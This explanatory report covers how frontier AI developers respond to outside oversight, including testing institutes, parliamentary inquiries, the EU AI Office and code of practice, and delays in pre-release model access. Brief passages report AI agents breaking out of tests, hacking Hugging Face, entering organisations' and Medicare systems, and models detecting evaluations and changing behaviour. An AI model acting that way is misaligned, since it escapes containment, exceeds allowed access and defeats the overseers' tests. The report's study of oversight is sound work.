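# How AI developers respond to new forms of outside oversight

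## What counts as an outside oversight channel, and what counts as using it?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; and Elon Musk's xAI. For years these companies tested their own models and decided who else could examine them. Since 2023 governments have been adding outside oversight. Britain and the United States set up institutes that test models. The European Union passed a general law on AI and created an office to enforce part of it. Parliaments opened inquiries, and some governments wrote or proposed rules requiring developers to report accidents and admit independent assessors.

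Each of these is an oversight channel, meaning a route by which an outside body can question, test, inspect or receive reports from an AI developer. A parliament can open one with a single vote, but getting a developer to use it is harder. Describing what the developer did is also difficult, because "engagement" can mean anything from declining an invitation by email to handing over an unreleased model for testing.

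### Five kinds of channel

A government testing institute employs scientists who probe models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It wants access to a developer's models, ideally before release, so people in the field call the work pre-deployment testing. The US AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 executive order and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum in August 2024 setting up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The British institute also tests by agreement, and neither body can force a company to hand over a model.

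Regulators enforce a law, so they can ask for more and do more about a refusal. Their usual tool is the request for information, a written demand for documents or answers, and its force depends on the statute behind it. For general-purpose AI, the main example is the EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission that can demand documents under the EU's AI Act and, since August 2026, can seek fines. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, accompanies the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes it as a voluntary tool. A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the code, while other companies have to prove compliance some other way.

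Legislative inquiries seek testimony and documents, mostly on matters of public concern rather than a particular breach of law. They mainly invite people to take part. Some can also issue a subpoena or summons, a legal order to testify or produce documents, but how effective this power is varies greatly between parliaments.

A public consultation asks for opinions on a policy that a government or committee has not yet settled, and nobody has to answer. It is also the only channel here that plainly offers the developer something in return. Both houses of the Australian Parliament created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Clayton Utz for business readers, described a submission as a chance to shape federal policy and gave the closing date as 14 September. The example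 also shows that the channels overlap, since most parliamentary inquiries include a consultation in the form of written submissions. A company can make a submission and skip the hearing.

Reporting and audit duties differ from all of these because nobody has to ask each time. The law names an event or a date, and the developer must then report or let an independent assessor in. The AI Act already obliges makers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an Australian government plan of 10 November 2026 that would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, with a new AI safety regulator to enforce both duties. The joint committee's final report was more detailed and envisaged embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer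 and have access like an employee's. Neither the plan nor the report's proposals are law yet. The weak point of any reporting duty is that the company often knows about the event before the government does, and sometimes only the company knows.

### Formal standing and the power to compel

A channel has formal standing when its role has a recognised basis, such as a statute, a parliamentary resolution or a signed agreement. Formal standing entitles a body to make requests, but it does not necessarily give the body any power to act when a request is refused, as a British case from before the present AI boom shows.

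In 2018 a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation wanted to hear from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Its chairman, Damian Collins, later told fellow MPs that the committee could only invite him, because he was neither a British national nor a resident and it could summon a foreigner only if he was in the country (Parallel Parliament's *Damian Collins* (2019) reproduces the exchange). Andrew Kennon, a former senior Commons official, recalled in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* (2018) that the American chief executive of Kraft Foods refused to appear in 2011 over the takeover of Cadbury, and that nobody could have served an order on her outside the United Kingdom. Rupert Murdoch obeyed a summons over phone hacking the same year, and Kennon wrote that the assumption is that his British business interests made it worth his while. Fear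 of punishment can hardly have been the reason, since the Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880.

The Australian Senate has stronger powers on paper. They come from section 49 of the constitution, and Harry Evans, a former clerk of the Senate, could find no known legal limit to them. He called the existing limits essentially self-imposed in the Australian Senate's *The Senate's Power to Obtain Evidence*. A committee can summon witnesses and require documents only if the Senate gives it that power, according to the Australian Senate's *General committee provisions*. The Senate can punish a refusal with up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a corporation. It had never used either penalty by July 2023, according to the Australian Senate's *Rights and responsibilities of witnesses before Senate committees*. The corporate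 fine would be unlikely to deter a frontier developer anyway. OpenAI said in 2026 that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on checking records of its AI agents' possible misconduct, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and at that rate the maximum fine would pay for about fifty minutes of checking.

A committee's power to summon witnesses is weaker still when the witness is abroad. The Australian Senate's *Chapter 17*, the witness chapter of its practice manual, says that foreigners can be summoned while they are in Australia, as can corporations there with foreign parent companies. It says that summoning people who are abroad, or acting against them for failing to co-operate, would be unfair because Australian law cannot protect them from the consequences their testimony may have under another country's law. A Senate committee can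 therefore order a developer's Australian subsidiary to produce documents, but it can only invite the chief executive in San Francisco to testify.

Courts have been reluctant to narrow these powers domestically. In 2018, witnesses challenged a joint committee's power to make them attend, and the High Court of Australia refused interim relief. It found no serious question to be tried and said that Parliament should generally resolve such issues itself.

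American committees have stronger enforcement powers. Since 1857 they have been able to refer an ignored subpoena to a federal prosecutor, and since 1978 they have also been able to seek a civil judgment (BBC, *Why Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg shouldn't be scared of men in tights*). Individual members of Congress do not have these powers, so when House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August 2026, their deadline of 24 August was only a request. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could get AI chief executives to testify under oath. In December 2026, by contrast, the Senate Banking Committee authorised its chairman to subpoena the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he failed to appear for questions about chip sales to China, even though he had promised to come (Hindustan Times, *US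 lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*). Lutnick is an official, but the same method would work for a developer.

So a plain yes or no in the last column of the table below would mislead in several rows.

| Channel | Created | Legal basis | Power to compel a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute (now AI Security Institute) | 2023 | No statute; agreements with developers | None |
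| US AI Safety Institute | After the 2023 executive order; first agreements August 2024 | Executive order and signed memoranda | None |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | AI Act | Can demand documents; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary tool under the AI Act | None, though the Act binds signers and non-signers alike |
| Australian Senate inquiry into AI and data centres | 13 May 2026 | Senate referral; section 49 of the constitution | Within Australia, if the Senate has given the committee that power; abroad, invitation only |
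| Australian Joint Select Committee on AI | 20 August 2026 | Resolutions of both houses | Depends on the powers in those resolutions |
| The same committee's call for submissions | Closed 14 September 2026 | As above | None; submissions are voluntary |
| House Democrats' questions to OpenAI | August 2026 | Letter from members of Congress | None |
| Australian AI Standards | Proposed 10 November 2026 | Not yet law | None yet; would make evaluation and incident reports mandatory |

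### Five levels of uptake

Uptake is a developer's actual use of a channel. It runs from first contact to supplying whatever the channel was created to obtain, and five levels are enough to place most cases:

1. No reply. The channel is open, or a request has arrived, and the developer does nothing that anyone outside can see.
2. Contact. The developer answers, but only to decline, acknowledge, ask a question or propose another date.
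3. Partial participation. It does some of what the channel asks and leaves out a part that matters.
4. Full formal participation. It signs the whole agreement, or the witness whom the committee asked for appears.
5. Delivery. The outside body gets the information or access that it sought.

In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both declined to appear before an Australian Senate inquiry, and Anthropic asked for another date (Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*). This counts as contact. Asking for another date is friendlier than a flat refusal and may lead to testimony later, but the inquiry had none that day. xAI's response to the EU code counts as partial participation because it signed the safety and security chapter but not the transparency and copyright chapters. Cases where a company sends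 a substitute are harder to classify. If a committee asks for the chief executive and gets the head of policy, the sensible test is whether the committee accepted the substitute and whether the substitute could answer its questions.

Levels four and five are the easiest to confuse, partly because a signing ceremony or a televised hearing makes news and the later handover of files usually doesn't. The American memoranda of 2024 were frameworks for access, and whether developers actually gave access was settled later, for each model. Signing the EU code is likewise a promise about documentation and risk management that the company still has to carry out, and signing without changing anything is symbolic participation.

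Hearings have the same gap. A witness before a Senate committee may object to a question on any ground or ask to answer in private. The committee can insist on an answer, but according to the manual, members in practice often drop the question or find another way to get the information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability requires three things: information about what an agent did, a debate in which the agent must justify it, and judgment, meaning that someone can impose consequences. A hearing provides the debate, but legislators who haven't received the information beforehand must rely on whatever the company chose to bring.

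Developers don't all move through the levels in order. A developer can refuse to send a witness and still provide full written answers, which may be more useful than an hour of testimony. A channel can also produce information without any uptake by the developer. In the Facebook affair, the Commons committee reportedly obtained internal Facebook papers from Six4Three, a company that was fighting Facebook in an American court.

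Rost notes that recent models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. An institute may therefore reach the wrong conclusion even when a company gives it everything it asked for, which would be a failure of oversight but not of uptake.

### Measuring how long a company took

Engagement lag is the time from a starting event, such as a channel opening or a request arriving, to a particular act by the developer. Reports of it should specify both the event and the act, because choosing different ones can greatly change the length of the lag.

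In the Senate inquiry, the companies' response time depends on the starting date chosen. The Australian Senate's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) records that the Senate referred the subject to a committee on 13 May 2026, with terms of reference that included deals between the government and global AI companies. *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026) reported on 26 September that a Senate inquiry led by the Greens, apparently this one, had asked the two chief executives to appear. By then, an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 28 September, news came that neither man would attend. The companies' answer came about two days after the reported request and 138 days after the referral.

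Response times are better measured from the date a channel was created if it is open to anyone, as consultations and voluntary codes are, and from the date of the request if it calls named witnesses. In the Senate inquiry into data centres, there is a good case for the request date, because the Medicare breach happened in June, after the referral, and in May nobody could have expected the chief executives to be called to explain it. But the inquiry took submissions from anyone, and its terms included global AI companies from the first day, so a developer could have contributed without an invitation. Where the two dates differ by months, it is worth giving both.

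Incident reports need a third measure of delay, which starts with the incident or with the company's discovery of it. The Australian government learned of the June breach in September, from an email that OpenAI sent to the agency running Medicare. OpenAI had not left any request unanswered in between, because the government did not know there was anything to ask about.

A new government institute has to hire testers and settle terms before it can use a model, so the government rather than the developer is responsible for some of the months between the institute's founding and its first agreement. A developer that never replies has no lag to measure, so an average of only those that replied leaves out the slowest and makes developers look faster than they are. The record should list developers that haven't replied as still open, with the number of days so far.

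## How long did governments wait for access to models?

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the last day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments would help test new AI models before release, which he called "a landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Many later complaints about slow access stem from that announcement. Critics also said that nobody had published the agreement, which made it hard to tell whether a company was late or had never promised anything.

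### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The UK government did publish a text the same day, *Safety Testing* (2023). It is a chair's statement, which gives the host's account of what a meeting concluded and which participants don't sign. It lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. According to the statement, these companies and the governments present "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that testing should happen both before and after deployment, and they expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice.

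No company promised to hand over a particular model, or to do so by a particular date. The statement does not specify how much notice an institute would get, which version of a model it would see, or what would happen if a test went badly.

It also divides the work by country. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and they planned to share the results with other countries where they could do so safely. Most of the companies present were American, so on a literal reading the US government would oversee most of the testing, and the UK government would partly depend on the results the US shared.

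British ministers and officials described the outcome in stronger terms. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), said countries and companies agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external testing occurs. The government's summary of the whole summit said they had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Sunak also welcomed an agreement by the companies to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models, but gave no terms for it. The executives quoted in the press release were more careful. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with the new British institute, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was excited to see it launch, but neither mentioned access before release.

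These differences began to matter within six months. In spring 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had given the British institute access for pre-release testing. Anthropic had released new models in March, also without giving the institute early access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

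Critics accused the companies of breaking a promise, which overstates what the published text committed them to. It expressed an ambition to collaborate, with no deadline, and Clegg's preference for the American institute is consistent with the clause about models developed at home. But the companies did less than they had let the public believe. They let a prime minister announce, at a summit they attended, that models would go through joint testing before release, and they didn't dispute this in their comments to the press. Britain also needed some of those months to prepare, because its institute first had to build a testing process in time for the models of 2024.

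### What the British institute receives

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer that the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). That total combines tests before and after release, so it doesn't show how often companies gave the institute early access.

The evidence of early access is better for 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The UK government then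 wrote to business leaders, saying that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's related model for the general public, before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Narayan gave the fullest description of the arrangement in evidence to a House of Commons committee on 8 July 2026, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that Britain was the only country apart from the United States with pre-deployment access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said that the institute had evaluated all of their recent core frontier models, though he didn't know whether it had evaluated the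 first generation. He made no such claim for Meta, Microsoft or xAI, all of which had taken part at Bletchley.

Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, was less impressed. He pointed out that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a "compressed testing window". Narayan replied that the institute had carried out a "pretty full set" of evaluations and offered to send the committee more detail. Both may be right, since an institute can run many tests on a model without seeing the version that customers get or having time to finish. That would put the developer between partial participation and delivery on the scale of uptake, a distinction that is lost if a report says only that the institute "had access".

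### The American agreements

The American institute had written terms for access with OpenAI and Anthropic ten months after the Bletchley summit. According to NIST, the memoranda of 29 August 2024 also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to give both companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

The next three companies took much longer. The Trump administration had by then renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned it towards national security. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This was two and a half years after all three had taken part in the Bletchley session, and about twenty months after OpenAI and Anthropic had reached their agreements. The delay looks odd for Google DeepMind in particular, because by Narayan's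 account it was giving its recent models to the British.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI can evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the developers. Companies often supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests shows testers little of what it could do if someone got round its refusals. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done on classified systems. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

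The five companies' agreements are voluntary commitments rather than contracts, and any company can withdraw whenever it likes, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally skip the test and release the model anyway. Meta is not among the five, although The Next Web counted them as all the major frontier developers. Neither of NIST's two announcements mentions Meta or Amazon, although both companies took part at Bletchley and Clegg had named the American institute as Meta's main partner.

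The results of the agreements soon became harder to see. In May the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Two sources told Transformer that testing continued as before. That is hard to reconcile with reports that most of CAISI's staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared (Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staff member).

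Transformer also compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The documents list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which may be enough to explain the difference. CAISI may also have reported some findings only in secret.

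In June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Fable went offline for the public. The government didn't use the testing agreements to stop the release. At its request, OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. President Trump had signed an executive order that month creating a voluntary testing programme, but Hyperdimensional argued that in practice it worked as a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline. According to Transformer, though, the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, and CAISI's evaluations had little effect on it. CAISI understood the model best, but it had no authority over the release, and the officials who decided didn't have to follow its advice.

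### Five months for Mythos in the EU

The European Union had a law on AI and an office to enforce it, but in spring 2026 it had no access to Anthropic's model Mythos. By May the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called these good exchanges but would not speculate about whether access would follow, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier avoided the question. With no known request date, the months of delay given below are counted from other events.

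In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access to Anthropic's Mythos model (Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*). Late that month Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Clubic dates the agreement in principle to June. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version of the model.

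Negotiations over the type and scope of ENISA's access took up part of the time between the offer and the handover. Bloomberg gave no details of the disagreement, but the press briefing in May suggests what was unresolved. The Commission had not yet decided which of its bodies should receive such models (it was considering ENISA, the AI Office and the department responsible for digital policy). Journalists also asked how it would keep a model that can break into computer systems from falling into the wrong hands, and Regnier offered no specifics. A company could reasonably want answers to both questions before handing anything over, and only the Commission could give them at that point.

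The US government also had a say in when others got access. In May the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to organisations beyond the first group of partners, The Next Web reported. Mint, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model, and that European officials raised the matter with Washington. Washington then restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable. It later eased the restrictions, but Business Standard reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved. We can't tell from this record how much of the summer's delay Anthropic caused. It offered access within two months of the April announcement, and for part of the time that followed it could not have provided that access without the US government's consent.

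The EU waited about five months from the April announcement and a little over three from the offer. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners, which also gives three months. All three counts end on the day the Commission confirmed the access, since neither it nor Anthropic gave the date ENISA first used the model. Anthropic declined to comment.

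OpenAI moved first, offering the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, in May without public pressure. Regnier contrasted a company "proactively offering" access with the slower talks about Mythos. It is unclear when anyone in Brussels started using the model. Mint wrote in early June that the EU had secured access in May, but it gave no day and may have been describing the offer. The next firm evidence is from September, when Regnier said that ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, but didn't mention GPT-5.5 Cyber by name (Sfrijan, 2026, *UE obține acces la Mythos 5*). Access could therefore have started at any time between May and September.

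According to Clubic, ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI launched it on 3 September. The wait was far shorter than for Mythos 5, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI was more willing to share, because the two companies were not equally free to do so. OpenAI made its first offer before the June export controls, which applied to Anthropic's models by name.

ENISA's access also came after release in both cases. By then an agency can still look for flaws in Europe's own systems and prepare defences, but it can no longer tell the developer about a problem before anyone else has the model.

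### The newest version stays in America

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so Mythos 5 already had a successor when ENISA's access to it was confirmed. The Commission's spokesman said that ENISA would not get the new version. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute had not received it either.

A letter from a named official now supports the British account, which previously relied on an unnamed source. In September, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left the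 institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

A second report followed on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico, the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". If that is true, Anthropic may have had no real choice about Mythos 5.1. Yet the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same first week of September, as the Cabinet Office confirmed in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. A rule that American testers go first could explain both cases, if OpenAI's model cleared its review in time and Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic could also have made the decision itself. Neither company replied to ITPro's questions about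 the reported request before ITPro published its article.

| Model | Launch | British institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos (first version) | April 2026 | Before release | No access by the May briefing |
| Mythos 5 | About June 2026, to selected partners | Before release | Confirmed 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Not at launch | None as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Before release | About a week after launch |

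British ministers spent the following weeks trying to repair the arrangement. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said they had raised it with the US government and the developers at a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and again at the United Nations in New York (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). He announced that the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so it is unclear from his announcement whether Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1. Asked how secure the access was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

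That is a change of tone from July, when he had defended voluntary access on its results. He argued then that no country he knew of, at least outside the United States, had a law that got it models before release, that Britain got them because its testers were good enough for companies to want their help, and that any new mechanism would have to do better. Companies do seem to value the testing, and the British institute gets more from them than the EU does with a law behind it. But the testers' skill did not help when the American government objected, or when Anthropic kept a model in the United States. A British statute would not have overridden American export controls either. It could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the pressure on a company would have depended on how much it valued the British market. By August the government had not announced any such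 requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

### Why a test is not an approval

British officials have told Parliament that a government test before release does not mean the government has cleared the model, though people often assume it does. On 13 October de Zoete told the Business and Trade Committee, which also questioned four AI companies at the hearing, that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. He acknowledged that it cannot prevent a company from releasing a model the institute considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, which oversees the institute, agreed that the whole regime is voluntary for now (Infobae). In July, Maynard had put it to Narayan that Britain couldn't stop these models from being released. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan answered,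 adding that Britain couldn't stop highly capable Chinese ones either.

The institute can tell the developer what it found, and the developer can then strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. It also shares its understanding of the risks with the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Both are useful, but the company still decides whether to release the model. When a developer mentions the institute's tests in the documents it publishes with a model, readers learn that the tests took place and perhaps what they found, but not whether the institute thought the model safe enough to release, because it gives no such opinion. Maynard's examples from July show how large the difference can be between a model being tested and being safe enough to release.

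Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told the committee that if the institute or the intelligence services warned of a danger, the company would look into it at once and could pause the model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if any of these bodies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Anthropic, however, would judge whether the evidence was convincing. Both men also said that their companies' ability to switch off a model depends on who is running it, since other firms sometimes host their models on infrastructure that the developer doesn't fully control (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). A developer warned after release may therefore need another firm's help to act.

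## How did companies respond to the EU AI Office before and after it could fine them?

The European case is close to a before-and-after comparison. Companies that make general-purpose AI models have had legal duties in the EU since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. During that year, it could do little more than remind them of their obligations.

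According to the European Commission, the Act requires every provider (a company that puts a model on the EU market) to keep technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk", mostly the most capable ones, must also notify the Commission of those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to publish the training summary, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

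The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that this applies even to companies headquartered outside the EU. The Swiss news site cash.ch puts the maximum fine for inadequate safety measures at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, far above the Australian Senate's maximum.

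### What signing the code changes

The code of practice came out three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety chapter applies only to makers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, that chapter requires a signatory to write a safety framework before it releases a model, covering what triggers an evaluation, how the company will reduce each kind of risk and who is responsible. The signatory must also revise the framework after incidents and decide whether the risks are acceptable before it proceeds with development or release.

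In return for a company's signature, the European Commission concentrates on checking that the company follows the code. Under the Commission's guidance on signing, if a company had not carried out every commitment straight after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up. A signatory can withdraw at any time. Signing in August 2025 was therefore fairly easy, since the demanding work came later and nobody could yet impose a fine.

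The Commission expects a company that doesn't sign the code to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code's measures. A company that rejects the code may therefore still measure itself against it. The Commission also warns in its guidance that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

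As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole code and xAI as a signatory to one chapter. The list did not include Meta or the best-known Chinese developers.

| Company | Chapters signed | What it must show by other means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and 15 others | All three | Nothing further, if they follow the code |
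| xAI | Safety and security | Compliance on transparency and copyright |
| Meta | None | Compliance with every duty that applies to it |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and other large Chinese developers | None | The same as Meta |

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code appeared. Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, who objected that the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also endorsed a complaint from European companies that such over-reach would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe.

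The Commission says that signatories gain more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods, which is the opposite of Kaplan's claim. It also published further guidance on the rules on the day of his statement. Kaplan's claim that the code goes beyond the Act is harder to dismiss. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but an adequate code can still go further than the law. A company that believes it does is entitled to follow the law alone. But Kaplan didn't specify in the statement which measures Meta had in mind, so nobody can judge whether they exceed the Act.

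Meta's refusal to sign and OpenAI's and Google's signatures are all weak evidence of how the companies treat the safety of their models. Their publications during the following year are better evidence.

### A year of duties without fines

The duty to provide training summaries is the easiest for outsiders to check, because companies must make them public. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, looked for the summaries when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group found 39 and believed another 20 models should have had one, not counting older models with the later deadline. The group graded 38 of the summaries on the information they contained. Most got a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness.

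The official template asks for the domains a company has crawled, but according to AIAL, no provider named the websites it crawls. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which edition, so a publisher couldn't tell whether its pages were included. Several summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

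Signing the code did not reliably predict what a company published. xAI had declined the transparency and copyright chapters but published a summary for Grok, though the part about removing illegal content did not mention child sexual abuse material. OpenAI had signed the whole code and published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL acknowledges that OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for Sol if Sol derives from Luna. AIAL's grades are preliminary and rest on its own reading of the law, but the missing website names do not depend on those grades. AIAL could find only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

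In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future, a group that campaigns for openness, suggests that disclosures were thin because companies could delay for a year without consequences, and each may have been waiting for a competitor to publish the first complete report. Open Future also suspects that they were reluctant to admit how much they all rely on the same public data. Part of the delay may have been due to short notice, since the code came out only three weeks before the duties began, and the Commission itself accepted that signatories would need time. That could explain a slow autumn in 2025, but hardly summaries that were still missing the following August. AIAL also noticed that many additional companies had published their summaries by the day enforcement began, which fits the suspicion that companies cared more about when fines began than when the duty did.

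The AI Office talked privately with companies throughout. Mätzler, who saw this at first hand because his firm represents model makers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some companies used this informal channel, but Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said that others had never answered the Office's informal questions about copyright.

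In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about these incidents before making them public. Both companies knew that the AI Office could not yet fine them but would be able to two days later. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

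### The first formal requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described two sets of requests for information. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Office asked how they protect a model from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

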